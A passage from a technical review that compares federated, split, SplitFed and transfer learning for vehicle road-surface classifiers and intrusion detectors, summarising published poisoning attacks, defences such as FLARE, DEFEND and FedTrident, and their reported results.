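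Lam and colleagues do report recall, the share of attacks caught, for one group in CAN-MIRGU, the suspension attacks, in which the intruder silences a control unit instead of sending messages. Recall stayed near 50% in every setting, even when all 100 clients flipped all their labels. Lam and colleagues reason that the attack messages look the same as benign ones, so flipping their labels changes nothing. A constant recall of 50% is no evidence of robustness, though, because a detector that catches half of the attacks will still catch half after all its answers are reversed.

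The paper's figures run against its conclusion that adding compromised clients may do more harm than flipping more labels on each. Accuracy was 58.2% when 60 clients flipped 80% of their labels and 73.4% when 80 clients flipped 60%. Both settings corrupt 48% of all labels, but fewer clients with more heavily poisoned data did more damage. A likely reason is that a client with 80% of its labels flipped learns a strongly inverted rule, while one with 60% flipped has such mixed evidence that it learns little.

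## Choosing between federated, split and transfer learning

The experiments on road surfaces, vehicle messages and car networks all used federated learning, with or without a server. In split learning, a vehicle trains only part of the model, and in transfer learning, it may not need other vehicles. Either approach might therefore limit what a malicious vehicle can corrupt. A comparison of all three in transport favoured split learning, but for reasons unrelated to poisoning.

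### Comparisons without an attacker

Otoum, Guizani and Mouftah (2022), in *On the Feasibility of Split Learning, Transfer Learning and Federated Learning*, proposed a split-learning intrusion detector for ITS infrastructure and compared it with federated and transfer-learning versions. According to the abstract, the split-learning detector had the highest accuracy and detection rate and outperformed the other two "by 2 to 5 % respectively", which probably means 2% over federated learning and 5% over transfer learning. The split-learning detector also used less power than the federated one.

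The study measures how well a trained model detects attacks on the network it monitors, not how well training withstands attackers. The abstract mentions no participant that tampers with training, and the measures it lists (accuracy, detection rate, precision and recall) describe a finished detector. The result is easy to misread because the full title ends with "for Preserving Security in ITS Systems".

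Split learning might have had this lead even if every participant were honest, because it can match training on a single machine, while federated averaging may not. Its lower power use is also expected, because each vehicle trains only a few layers.

A more recent comparison produced a different ranking. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Distributed Learning Frameworks in AI-Driven Network Intrusion Detection*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2026) trained the same small network by federated learning, split learning, SplitFed and gossip learning, in which nodes exchange models with random peers instead of using a server. Eight nodes shared the training part of 5G-NIDD, a set of 1.2 million traffic records from a 5G test network. A random quarter of the nodes dropped out in every round. The researchers assumed that all nodes were honest and did not study poisoning.

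When every node had the same mix of traffic, all four methods exceeded 97.4% accuracy. The table shows their accuracy in per cent when the mix differed between nodes.

| Data on the nodes | Federated | Split | SplitFed | Gossip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven mix of classes | 97.11 | 91.45 | 97.35 | 96.18 |
| One class per node | 84.33 | 45.52 | 95.88 | 59.77 |

Jeong and colleagues say split learning did poorly because each node kept its own outer part of the model and these parts were never synchronised. The figures may not apply to the original protocol, in which each client passes this part to the next. Passing it on would probably not solve the problem entirely, because a network that has just trained on a single class tends to lose accuracy on the others.

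Split learning performs worse when data is as uneven as a vehicle fleet's, even without attackers. An experimenter who measured it only under attack could wrongly blame the attackers for that loss in performance.

### SplitFed and federated learning under the same attack

*Security Analysis of SplitFed Learning* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2022) is an early direct comparison of federated learning and SplitFed under the same model-poisoning attack. The experiments used image classifiers trained by 100 clients, 20 of them malicious.

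The attackers in this test know every honest client's update. For each parameter, they compute the honest clients' mean change $\bar u$ and its standard deviation $s$, and then all send

$$u_{\text{mal}} = \bar u - \gamma s$$

The attackers choose $\gamma$ to push the server's combined update as far as possible from $\bar u$. The update barely moves if $\gamma$ is too small, and the server's defence removes the attackers' values if it is too large.

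All the reported results include such a defence, a form of robust aggregation that limits the effect of a minority of extreme updates. For each parameter, the server either takes the median of the 100 values or uses a trimmed mean, dropping the 20 highest and 20 lowest values and averaging the other 60.

The researchers trained two older image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG11, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, which they divided evenly among the clients. They also trained a small custom network on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits that differ from client to client. For SplitFed, they cut each network at an early, middle or late layer. The table gives the fall in accuracy under attack, in percentage points.

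| Network and aggregation | Federated | SplitFed, early cut | SplitFed, middle cut | SplitFed, late cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, trimmed mean | 49.3 | 9.1 | 29.4 | 41.4 |
| AlexNet, median | 29.2 | 7.4 | 26.3 | 29.1 |
| VGG11, trimmed mean | 47.0 | 14.7 | 40.9 | 46.0 |
| VGG11, median | 39.5 | 6.8 | 36.9 | 39.5 |
| Custom, trimmed mean | 18.0 | 0 | 2.3 | 8.0 |
| Custom, median | 8.0 | 0 | 1.6 | 5.2 |

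According to the abstract, the loss was five times lower in SplitFed than in federated learning. For the photographs, this applies only to the early cut, where federated learning lost 3.2 to 5.8 times as much. At the late cut, the two schemes were within one point of each other in three of the four rows.

The AlexNet results also show that accuracy without an attack is a poor guide to robustness. With the trimmed mean, federated learning fell from 62.4% without an attack to 13.1% under attack, while SplitFed with the early cut fell from 63.1% to 54.0%.

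The zeros for the custom network need a caveat because the last two rows describe a milder test. At the learning rate used for the photographs, the attack pushed accuracy below 10%. The researchers then cut the rate to a tenth and began the poisoning only after several rounds. The tables also give a single figure per setting, with the random seed fixed at 42, so small differences between cells may be due to chance.

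SplitFed also lost accuracy more slowly than federated learning as the share of malicious clients grew. With AlexNet and the trimmed mean, raising that share from 10% to 15% increased the accuracy loss by 11 points in federated learning and by 4 in SplitFed. With the middle cut and 30% malicious clients, however, AlexNet did no better than guessing.

Khan and colleagues explain the result by the number of parameters a client controls. The defences limit how far each parameter can move, but they let through a small shift in all of them at once. If an attack moves each of $d$ parameters by $\varepsilon$, the model as a whole moves a distance of

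$$\sqrt{\varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon^2 + \dots + \varepsilon^2} = \varepsilon\sqrt{d}$$

An early cut makes $d$ small. In the road-surface example, a vehicle that holds 1.4% of ResNet-18's parameters could move them only about an eighth as far as it could move the parameters of the whole network.

This argument is right about the direction, but the damage is greater than it implies. In the usual VGG11 for images this small, a client holds about 0.8% of the parameters at the early cut, 10% at the middle one and 49% at the late one. If accuracy fell in proportion to distance, the loss at the middle cut would be about a third of the federated loss, but with the trimmed mean it was 87% of the federated loss. Early layers probably matter more than their share of the parameters suggests, because every later layer depends on their output.

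A more serious gap is that the attackers altered only the updates to the client's part of the model. Under federated learning, a client sends essentially nothing else, so the test covers the whole channel. Under SplitFed, a client also sends activations and labels to the main server, but the attackers did not alter either. Khan and colleagues suggest studying altered activations in future work.

### False labels reach every layer

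A smaller client part does not protect against label flipping. Suppose every vehicle takes one training step per round. In federated learning, vehicle $k$ returns $w - \eta\nabla\ell_k$, and the server's average is

$$w - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\nabla \ell_k$$

In SplitFed V1, the main server updates its layers by the same formula, and averaging the vehicles' outer parts gives the same result for the remaining layers. Both schemes therefore produce the same model from the same labels, true or false, wherever the network is split. With several steps per round the two models differ, but there is no obvious reason why SplitFed would be safer.

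Zahir Ismail and Shukla (2023), in *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in SplitFed Learning*, measured how false labels affect SplitFed. Ten clients trained a network to classify handwritten digits, and five trained one to classify heartbeats in electrocardiogram (ECG) recordings into five types. They tested each network with an earlier and a later cut. In the untargeted attack, malicious clients gave all their examples the same label. In the targeted attack, they relabelled one class as another. A distance-based variant took the false label from the example least like the one under attack.

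With 40% of clients malicious, the untargeted attack reduced accuracy on heartbeats from 88.9% to 33.9% with the earlier cut and to 26.5% with the later one. On digits, accuracy fell from about 96.5% to 89.9% and 86.1%, respectively. Zahir Ismail and Shukla report most of their accuracy losses as relative percentages. Their "61.89%" for heartbeats is a fall of 55 percentage points, so it is not directly comparable with the percentage-point losses that Khan and colleagues report.

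The targeted attack lowered overall accuracy on heartbeats by less than seven points, but with the later cut, recall for one type of heartbeat fell from 0.99 to 0.10. As with the road-surface classifiers, overall accuracy did not reflect most of the damage to the attacked class. Zahir Ismail and Shukla did not test the attacks on federated learning, so their results cannot show which scheme is safer.

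### Attacks through the activations

In the same year, Wan, Ning and colleagues (2023), in *MISA*, set out to refute the claim that SplitFed is robust. Their attack corrupts both parts of the model. To reach the main server's layers, a malicious client replaces the activations $h$ of each example with

$$\hat h = 0.05\,h + 0.95\,\bar h - 1.5\,\delta$$

where $\bar h$ is the mean of the attackers' activations for that class and $\delta$ their standard deviation. The result is close to a typical activation for the class, shifted by an amount that should still look plausible. The small remainder of $h$ keeps the false activations from being identical, which would give them away.

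For the client's part of the model, the attackers search for the largest change that keeps their model no further from the honest ones, in total squared distance, than the most unusual honest model is from the rest. They try three directions of change and learn during training which works best. Wan and colleagues say that the attack needs little knowledge, and it does work when the attackers don't know how the server aggregates updates. However, the formula for the largest change uses the honest clients' models, which clients in SplitFed do not see. A real attacker would have to estimate them from its own clean training.

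The test used CIFAR-10 and 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The network had five convolutional layers and was split at the third. The table gives the drop in accuracy in percentage points, and the row for altered parameters refers to the attack by Khan and colleagues.

| Attack on SplitFed | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| Altered parameters | 27.8 | 30.8 |
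| MISA, activations only | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| MISA, client's part only | 30.0 | 22.7 |
| MISA, both | 33.0 | 37.9 |

Altering the activations alone did little. Altering both the activations and the parameters made the loss under the median considerably larger than the sum of the losses from altering each separately, which Wan and colleagues explain as a mismatch between the two halves of the model. Under the trimmed mean, the combined loss was slightly smaller than the sum.

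The older attack already caused a drop of about 30 points in this test, so the 2022 results for middle and late cuts showed much of the weakness that MISA exposes. MISA increases the drop by five to seven points and doesn't require the attacker to know the server's defence. The test again lacks a federated baseline, so although Wan and colleagues show that SplitFed can fail badly, they don't show that it fails as badly as federated learning would.

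Wan and colleagues varied only how one data set was divided among clients, and every attack did more damage as the division became less even. Even with nearly uniform data, MISA reduced accuracy by about 20%. Khan and colleagues concluded instead that attacks are stronger when clients have similar data, but they compared different data sets under different attack schedules, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of uneven data.

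*Evaluating Security and Robustness for Split Federated Learning Against Poisoning Attacks* (2024) tests SplitFed on four data sets against attacks that alter data, labels, client-side parameters and activations, alone and in combination. Most of the attacks either disrupted models that had converged or kept lowering accuracy after the attack had stopped. Defences borrowed from federated learning reduced the harm but did not eliminate it. The number of clients, the amount of data that passes the cut and the type of split all affected robustness.

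### Recent results without a defence

Two later papers on defences include results for SplitFed with plain averaging, which has no defence against the attacks. *HealSplit* (Xie and Lyu, 2025) used 10 clients, and *TOFD* (Xie, Huang and Lyu, 2026) used 100. In both, a fifth of the clients were malicious, and all clients trained ResNet-18 on handwritten digits. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

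| What the attackers altered | 10 clients, even data | 100 clients, even data | 100 clients, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.90 | 95.58 | 93.63 |
| Images | 10.12 | 10.73 | 10.29 |
| Parameters of the client's part | 44.74 | 18.56 | 16.21 |
| Activations | 96.90 | 91.87 | 74.95 |
| Labels | 79.23 | 60.02 | 48.53 |
| Parameters and activations | 68.22 | 65.72 | 56.27 |
| Labels and activations | 64.82 | 43.01 | 29.34 |

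With ten digits, random guessing is 10% accurate, so the altered images left the model no better than chance. However, the attack's definition sets no limit on how much an image may change, whereas a real vehicle's altered images would have to look like roads to pass any inspection.

Altered activations alone did little harm when the data were even, as in MISA, but much more when the data were uneven. Adding false labels increased the harm, but combining altered activations with altered parameters led to higher accuracy than altering the parameters alone. Wan and colleagues found the opposite under the median, so attacking both channels does not always do more damage. The outcome probably depends on whether the attackers tune the two changes to each other.

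The results for false labels are hard to reconcile with earlier ones. Zahir Ismail and Shukla also trained SplitFed on handwritten digits with a fifth of the clients malicious, and with the earlier cut their untargeted attack lowered accuracy by about half a point. Here, false labels lowered it by 18 to 45 points. The networks and the choice of false labels differ, but the step size may matter more. Xie and Lyu list a learning rate of 0.0001 for ordinary training and an "attack learning rate" of 0.01, as do Xie and colleagues. If malicious clients used the higher rate while training on false labels, each of their steps would be up to a hundred times larger than an honest client's, and the attack would be partly model poisoning.

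Ranking the schemes therefore requires a single experiment that runs the same attack on each. Only the 2022 test does this for SplitFed and federated learning, and it covers only altered parameters. Like most later work on SplitFed, it used photographs and handwriting, so its figures should not be used to predict how a fleet of vehicles would perform.

### Where to cut the model

The evidence on the position of the cut is more consistent. In Khan and colleagues' tests, losses grew as clients held more layers. Wan and colleagues tested four cut positions, and every attack became more effective as the cut moved deeper. Zahir Ismail and Shukla saw the same tendency with false labels, though the differences were smaller and they tested only two positions per network.

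An early cut is therefore safer against altered parameters and reduces computation on the vehicle, but it increases data traffic. The table applies this choice to the road-surface example, with ResNet-18 and 5,880 images per vehicle. The traffic figures include activations and returned gradients, at two bytes per value.

| Cut after residual group | Share of parameters on the vehicle | Activation values per image | Traffic for one pass over the data |
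|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 200,704 | 4.7 GB |
| 2 | 6.1% | 100,352 | 2.4 GB |
| 3 | 24.9% | 50,176 | 1.2 GB |

Moving the cut from the third group to the first would give a malicious vehicle about an eighteenth as many parameters to alter, but it would quadruple the traffic.

An early cut would also give that vehicle four times as many activation values per image, so it could alter fewer parameters but more activations. Khan and colleagues expected the size of the activations to affect an attack's success, but the experiments that moved the cut do not isolate this effect. An operator who picks an early cut for security would need to test altered activations at that cut rather than rely on results for altered parameters.

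### Split learning with one client at a time

*A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* lists the lack of robust training integrity checks among the main limitations of split learning. It also warns that colluding clients can exploit the fixed order in which clients take turns.

The simulations in *Pigeon-SL* give some idea of how much damage honest clients can repair between attacks. Park, Quek and Seo tested plain split learning and SplitFed under three attacks: flipped labels, altered activations and altered gradients. In the gradient attack, a malicious client changes the gradient it receives before using it to update its own layers.

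On handwritten digits, plain split learning fluctuated from round to round under flipped labels and altered gradients, while SplitFed trained steadily. Plain split learning still converged quickly on the digits under altered activations, but the same attack stopped it from learning anything on the CIFAR-10 photographs. SplitFed learned the photographs under all three attacks, but very slowly.

Honest clients could evidently repair much of the damage on the easy task but too little on the harder one. The swings are a problem even when the model recovers, because an operator who releases the final model might release one that a malicious vehicle has just changed.

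SplitFed looks safer than plain split learning here, but the slow training may come from the scheme itself rather than the attacks. The experiment also leaves out federated learning. Neither this test nor the one by Otoum and colleagues supports a claim that split learning withstands poisoning better than federated learning.

### Poisoning in transfer learning

In transfer learning, the number of vehicles an attack affects depends on where the attacker introduces the corruption. A fault in the source model passes to every vehicle whose own model is built from it. An attacker could corrupt the source model by breaking into one developer's training system, without compromising any vehicles.

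Whether local training removes the fault depends on the vehicle's data. If the source model learned to classify water as dry, training on correctly labelled images of water will tend to correct the error, but a vehicle in a dry region will keep it because its data contain no such images.

A backdoor is harder to remove, for a reason visible in the arithmetic of the last layer. Suppose that layer computes the score for "dry" as

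$$z_{\text{dry}} = \sum_j w_j h_j$$

where the $h_j$ are features computed by earlier layers, and that $h_1$ is zero unless a small yellow square is in view. With the usual loss for classification, the gradient for the weight on this feature is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_1} = (p_{\text{dry}} - y_{\text{dry}})\,h_1$$

where $p_{\text{dry}}$ is the predicted probability of "dry" and $y_{\text{dry}}$ is 1 if the label is "dry" and 0 otherwise. Ordinary local images contain no yellow square, so $h_1$ is zero, the gradient is zero and $w_1$ stays as the attacker left it. Real networks rarely separate their features so neatly, and further training may weaken a backdoor by changing features it shares with ordinary images.

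How the developer adapts the model also matters. Jeong and colleagues describe intrusion detectors that combine federated and transfer learning by freezing some layers and fine-tuning on each client. Freezing the early layers would preserve the feature that recognises the square. Replacing the last layer would delete the learned link between the square and "dry", but the feature would remain.

Bad local data affect far fewer cars. If one car adapts the source model with mislabelled images, only its own classifier gets worse, so a malicious owner gains little from doing this.

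When vehicles merge their adapted models, as in federated transfer learning, the system has the weaknesses of federated learning and the added risk of a poisoned source model. Accepting changes only to the last layer would give the server weak protection, even though a malicious vehicle could then alter far fewer parameters (3,078 of about 11 million in ResNet-18 with six classes). Those parameters determine which class the model predicts, and changing only a few of them can raise the score for "dry".

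No published study appears to have tested transfer learning against a poisoned source or poisoned local data on a transport task. The transfer-learning detector built by Otoum and colleagues did worse than split learning at detecting intruders, but that result does not show how it would cope with either kind of poisoning.

### The options side by side

Changing the scheme does little for an operator mainly worried about flipped labels, because false labels affect the whole model in all forms of joint training. If altered parameters are the greater threat, some evidence favours SplitFed with an early cut, provided the vehicles can handle the data traffic and the main server checks what it receives. Adapting a trusted model separately on each vehicle avoids attacks by other vehicles, but the vehicles then can't learn from each other.

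The cost column uses the road-surface example, with split models cut after the first residual group.

| Scheme | Exposure | Evidence under attack | Cost for each vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | Labels, images and the full update | Khan and colleagues: accuracy on photographs fell by 29 to 49 points despite robust aggregation | Trains the whole network; 43 MB per round |
| Distributed federated learning | As above, with full models sent straight to neighbours | Demir and colleagues: accuracy fell from 80.0% to 66.2% with 47 vehicles poisoned | Trains the whole network; traffic grows with the number of neighbours |
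| Split learning | Labels, images, activations and the only copy of the outer part | *Pigeon-SL*: unstable on digits under two attacks; learned nothing on photographs with altered activations | Trains 1.4% of the parameters; 4.7 GB per pass; waits for its turn |
| SplitFed | Labels, images, activations and a copy of the outer part | Khan and colleagues: 7 to 15 points lost on photographs with an early cut, 29 to 46 with a late one. Wan and colleagues: up to 38 points from a combined attack | Trains 1.4% of the parameters; 4.7 GB per pass; no waiting |
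| Transfer learning on one vehicle | The source model and the vehicle's own data | Apparently no test in transport | Downloads 21 MB once; adapts some or all layers |
| Federated transfer learning | The source model, plus everything exposed in federated learning | Apparently no test in transport | At most the cost of federated learning per round; may need fewer rounds |

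## Filtering poisoned updates in federated learning

False labels affect the whole model in every form of joint training, so an operator who stays with federated learning has to catch them when the server combines the updates. The server cannot see the labels, so it can only compare the updates with one another or test the model they produce. General filtering rules predate road classifiers trained across vehicle fleets, and most of them help little on road images. Filters designed for label flipping do much better, but their headline results don't include how many honest vehicles they discard.

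### Rules that work on any model

Suppose ten vehicles each send a value for one parameter. Nine send 0.10 and the tenth, an attacker, sends 5.0. The mean is $(9 \times 0.10 + 5.0)/10 = 0.59$, almost six times the value the other nine sent.

Khan and colleagues tested two rules, the median and the trimmed mean, which handle each parameter separately. The median here is 0.10, as is the trimmed mean if $b$, the number of values dropped at each end, is 1. Both rules rely on honest vehicles being in the majority and sending similar values. The trimmed mean also needs $b$ to be at least as large as the number of attackers.

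Krum compares whole updates. The server adds up the distances from each vehicle's update to the updates nearest to it, and the update with the smallest total becomes the new model. This works if honest updates lie close together and poisoned ones lie far away. In the example, Krum picks the update from one of the nine vehicles that sent 0.10.

These rules treat unusual values as suspicious. Suppose two of the nine honest vehicles come from a snowy region and send 1.0 because the parameter helps the model recognise snow. The other seven still send 0.10, and the attacker still sends 5.0.

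| How the server combines the values | Nine honest vehicles alike | Two of the nine from a snowy region |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Median | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Trimmed mean, $b = 1$ | 0.10 | 0.325 |
| Trimmed mean, $b = 3$ | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Krum | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Mean of the honest vehicles only | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The median and Krum give the same result as if the snowy vehicles had never joined. The trimmed mean with $b = 1$ comes close to the honest mean, but only because $b$ happens to match the number of attackers. An operator who prepares for three attackers in ten, the share in Liu and Papadimitratos's tests, would set $b = 3$ and discard the snowy vehicles' values along with the attacker's. If this happens in every round to the parameters that matter for snow, the fleet's model never learns from the snow data that only those two vehicles have.

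FoolsGold starts from the opposite suspicion. The server measures how closely the updates $u$ and $v$ of two vehicles point in the same direction,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

using only the output layer, and gives less weight to vehicles whose updates are very similar. The assumption is that attackers with a common goal resemble each other more than honest vehicles do. A lone attacker would escape this rule, while honest cars that drive the same roads in the same weather could lose influence.

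In FLAME, the server defends against backdoors by clustering the updates and removing outliers, shrinking any remaining updates that are unusually large, and adding random noise to weaken what is left of an attack. This works if honest updates form the main cluster and a small amount of noise is enough, since too much noise damages the model for everyone.

### The same rules on road images

*DEFEND* compares these rules under label flipping, with 30 malicious vehicles among 100. It tests each rule with three networks (ResNet-18, EfficientNet-B1 and DeiT-Tiny) on each of the three road tasks. The table shows each rule's average over the nine results, in per cent. The table also includes FLARE and DEFEND, two filters that Liu and Papadimitratos built for this attack.

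| Method | Source recall | Attack success rate | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no attack | 77.2 | 5.5 | 80.2 |
| Plain averaging | 39.6 | 37.5 | 71.6 |
| Krum | 35.3 | 34.6 | 64.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 39.9 | 34.4 | 64.8 |
| FLAME | 42.4 | 30.1 | 58.9 |
| Median | 48.1 | 28.2 | 72.6 |
| FoolsGold | 51.8 | 21.7 | 75.7 |
| FLARE | 59.2 | 18.9 | 75.9 |
| DEFEND | 79.8 | 5.2 | 76.9 |

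The row for plain averaging under attack includes the ResNet-18 friction result that looks like a copying error, but one doubtful entry out of nine can't change the overall result much.

Source recall was lower with Krum than with no defence. Liu and Papadimitratos explain that Krum adopts a single vehicle's model, which loses the benefit of training together and does serious harm when that vehicle is malicious. Krum may have selected a malicious vehicle's model for EfficientNet-B1 on friction, where 5% of water was classified correctly and 69% was classified as dry.

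The median and trimmed mean are weak against label flipping for a different reason. A vehicle that flips labels trains normally on mislabeled data, so its values are rarely as extreme as the 5.0 in the example. Most fall within the range of values from honest vehicles, where neither rule can single them out.

FoolsGold was the best of the general rules, probably because it assumes that attackers' updates resemble one another more than honest ones do. That fits this case, since all the attackers relabel the same class in the same way and uneven data make the honest vehicles differ. Even so, it recovered only about a third of the lost recall. FLAME lowered overall accuracy by 13 points compared with no defence.

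### FLARE and DEFEND

The last layer of a classifier computes each class's score with a separate output neuron. An attacker who relabels water as dry pushes the "water" and "dry" neurons in the opposite direction from the honest vehicles, while all vehicles train the other neurons similarly. Each output neuron in ResNet-18 has 513 parameters, so the clearest traces of the attack are in 1,026 of about 11 million values, and a comparison of whole models can easily miss them.

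Liu and Papadimitratos built FLARE on this observation in 2025. The server adds up how much the vehicles changed each output neuron and treats the two with the largest totals as the attacked classes. It then groups the vehicles by their changes at those two neurons only, using HDBSCAN, a clustering method that needs no preset number of groups. The server treats vehicles that fit no group as attackers and leaves them out of the average. Liu and Papadimitratos chose HDBSCAN because a random selection of vehicles may contain no attacker. With 12 malicious vehicles among 40 and eight picked per round, that happens in about 4% of rounds.

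In the tests with 40 vehicles, FLARE raised average source recall from 53.8% to 60.2%, compared with 77.1% without an attack. When 40% of vehicles were malicious, however, recall for severely uneven roads was higher with the trimmed mean (52.2%) than with FLARE (45.6%). FLARE's gains may be modest because attackers with the same goal send similar updates. Three such updates can form a dense group, which HDBSCAN would not label as outliers.

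DEFEND, from December 2025, finds the two neurons in the same way but clusters the vehicles with a Gaussian mixture model, which describes them as two bell-shaped groups and gives each vehicle a probability of belonging to either one. The server treats the denser group as poisoned, assuming that attackers with a common goal make similar changes.

After averaging the remaining updates, the server checks the new model's source recall and attack success rate for the two suspected classes. If either has worsened by more than a set amount (0.1 in the tests), the server returns to the previous model. This check requires the server to have its own labelled images. Taken literally, the printed algorithm would reject every model whose recall had not risen by at least 0.1, because it compares the change in recall with +0.1. The accompanying text describes a drop in recall, which is presumably what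 the researchers tested.

In the introduction and discussion, Liu and Papadimitratos report that DEFEND improved on the best earlier defence by an average of 24.99% in source recall and 15.78% in attack success rate. The paper's results table shows smaller gains of 18.9 and 11.3 percentage points. Other figures in the discussion support the smaller gain in recall, which was 16.3 points below the attack-free level with the best earlier defences and 2.6 points above it with DEFEND.

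The paper also concludes that DEFEND performs as well under attack as plain averaging does without one. This holds on average for source recall and attack success, but not for every measure. On the material task, DeiT-Tiny's overall accuracy under attack was 65.6% with DEFEND and 72.8% with no defence, compared with 80.3% when there was no attack. The defended model recognised gravel well but made many more errors on other surfaces.

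### How FedTrident detects poisoned updates

FLARE and DEFEND measure only how far each neuron moves. In *FedTrident*, published in 2026, Liu and Papadimitratos added the direction of the movement. Each round runs as follows:

1. For every vehicle $k$ and output neuron $l$, the server subtracts the old model's parameters from the vehicle's, which gives the change $\Delta_{k,l} = w_{k,l} - w_l$.
2. It measures the length of each change and adds up the lengths over all vehicles, $M_l = \sum_k \|\Delta_{k,l}\|$. This is the neuron's total size of change.
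3. It computes the average change $\mu_l$ and measures how much the $n$ vehicles disagree with it in direction:

$$I_l = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \cos(\Delta_{k,l},\, \mu_l)$$

4. It combines size and disagreement into a score, $S_l = M_l\,(1 + I_l)$.
5. It takes the two neurons with the highest scores as the source and target classes.
6. It collects every vehicle's changes at those two neurons and fits a Gaussian mixture model with two groups.
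7. It discards the denser group as poisoned and averages the other with equal weights.

The disagreement is 0 when every vehicle pushes a neuron in the same direction. In an example with ten vehicles, three relabel water as dry, so they push the "dry" and "water" neurons in the opposite direction to the seven honest vehicles. If all ten changes are equal in length, the average cosine is $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ and the disagreement is 0.6. All ten vehicles push the "fresh snow" neuron slightly further than the other two, but in the same direction, so its disagreement is 0.

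| Neuron | Size of change | Disagreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 11 | 0.6 | 17.6 |
| Water | 10 | 0.6 | 16.0 |
| Fresh snow | 12 | 0 | 12.0 |

A server that uses only size would pick "fresh snow" and "dry" and miss "water". If it also uses the disagreement, it picks the two attacked classes.

Honest vehicles can also disagree in direction. A car that has encountered no snow still trains the "fresh snow" neuron, because all its images have other labels. It pushes the neuron down, while a car in the mountains pushes it up. If three of the ten vehicles came from a dry coast and the other seven from the mountains, "fresh snow" could have the same disagreement of 0.6, which would give it a score of 19.2, the highest in the table. The server would then look for attackers at the wrong neuron, and the groups it found there might only reflect which region each vehicle came from.

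The method needs little computation. With 20 vehicles and ResNet-18, the server examines about 62,000 output-layer values in a round, while Krum compares complete 11-million-parameter models pair by pair. However, 20 vehicles are very few for estimating the shape of two groups in 1,026 dimensions, so the clustering probabilities may not reflect the real uncertainty about a borderline vehicle.

### FedTrident's results

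Liu and Papadimitratos tested FedTrident against eight baselines: plain averaging, the five general rules, FLARE and DEFEND. They used six networks on the three road tasks, again with 30 malicious vehicles among 100. FedTrident had the highest source recall and the lowest attack success rate in all 18 combinations of network and task. On average, it beat the best baseline in each combination by 9.49 percentage points in source recall and 4.47 in attack success rate.

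FedTrident's average source recall was 81.1% and its attack success rate 3.4%, compared with 76.3% and 5.2% for plain averaging without an attack. Removing attackers should not, by itself, give better results than training without an attack. Overall accuracy was slightly lower than without an attack (79.1% against 80.3%), so FedTrident may have made the models more likely to predict the attacked class, at the expense of other classes. On the friction task, this would mean some needless caution on roads without standing water.

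These figures are for the full system, which also excludes vehicles with poor ratings and subtracts their past updates from the model. Liu and Papadimitratos tested filtering alone on three networks, where it reached an average source recall of 68.5% and an attack success rate of 10.4%. These results are much better than FLARE's but clearly short of the attack-free level.

Adding exclusion brought the averages to 79.8% and 5.8%. DEFEND, which also filters and excludes, averaged 79.8% and 5.2% on the same networks and tasks. Measuring direction therefore made no visible difference there, and FedTrident's lead came from repairing the model. The two papers' results may not be fully independent, since one row has the same recall and overall accuracy to two decimals in both and may come from the same run.

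Much of the average gain comes from networks that *DEFEND* did not cover. The table includes two networks from *DEFEND* and two that *FedTrident* added. Each cell gives average source recall, then attack success rate, in per cent.

| Networks | No attack | DEFEND | FedTrident |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B1 | 76.3 / 5.8 | 79.4 / 5.0 | 84.2 / 3.6 |
| MobileNet-V3 and DenseNet-121 | 75.8 / 5.2 | 63.5 / 10.7 | 78.7 / 3.9 |

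DEFEND matched attack-free training on the networks in its own paper but fell 12 points short in source recall on the new ones. Its settings, chosen by experiment, may have suited the first networks. FedTrident could have the same weakness on an untested network. The ablation, which removed parts of the system, did not include MobileNet-V3 or DenseNet-121, so it can't show whether direction or repair made the difference on them.

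Further tests made the attack harder to identify. On the 27-class task, FedTrident's average source recall was 74.4% and the attack success rate against it was 0.6%, compared with 66.2% and 10.2% for the best baseline. In another test, the attackers relabelled water as wet for ten rounds and as dry for the remaining 50. With EfficientNet-B1, DEFEND's source recall on friction was 69.6%, about 11 points lower than under the fixed attack, while FedTrident's was 78.9%.

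All the attackers changed their target at the same moment, so they still formed a dense group. If some attackers relabelled water as dry while others relabelled ice as wet, the attack would involve four output neurons instead of two, and their updates would resemble each other less. That would undermine both the choice of two neurons and the rule that the denser group is poisoned.

FedTrident was also stable as the share of malicious vehicles rose to 40%. With DeiT-Tiny, the attack success rate never exceeded 5.6% on friction, 5.7% on material and 7.8% on unevenness. DEFEND was tested with up to half the fleet malicious, and at that share the attack success rate with EfficientNet-B1 reached 19.7% on material.

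Differences of a few percentage points call for caution, however. With no attackers, plain averaging with DeiT-Tiny had an attack success rate on friction of 3.4% in the main results but 8.2% in the test that varied the attackers' share, although the two settings should be the same. If ordinary variation between runs explains this gap, that variation is as large as FedTrident's average lead in attack success rate.

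The tests also limited how uneven the data was. Liu and Papadimitratos varied the Dirichlet parameter $\alpha$ from 1 up to a perfectly even split, and FedTrident's source recall stayed between 78.9% and 84.4%. But when each vehicle draws its mix of six classes with $\alpha = 1$, for any given class only about one vehicle in twenty has less than 1% of its images in that class. Vehicles with no snow images are therefore rare in these tests, whereas a fleet spread across a continent would have many.

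### Rounds without an attacker

A Gaussian mixture model with two groups always returns two groups, so FedTrident's algorithm labels the denser group as poisoned and discards it even when every vehicle in a round is honest. Liu and Papadimitratos raised this problem themselves when they chose HDBSCAN for FLARE, but DEFEND and FedTrident went back to a fixed number of groups.

With no attackers, the denser group probably consists of vehicles with similar data, such as commuters in the same city. If the server discards that group and it contains half the vehicles, the server trains on half the honest data in that round. This may do little harm to the model if the remaining vehicles have seen the same conditions. It does more harm if the discarded vehicles are a few cars from a snowy valley, because no other vehicles can supply similar images. Each discarded vehicle also loses rating points,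 so repeated mistakes could exclude an honest vehicle altogether.

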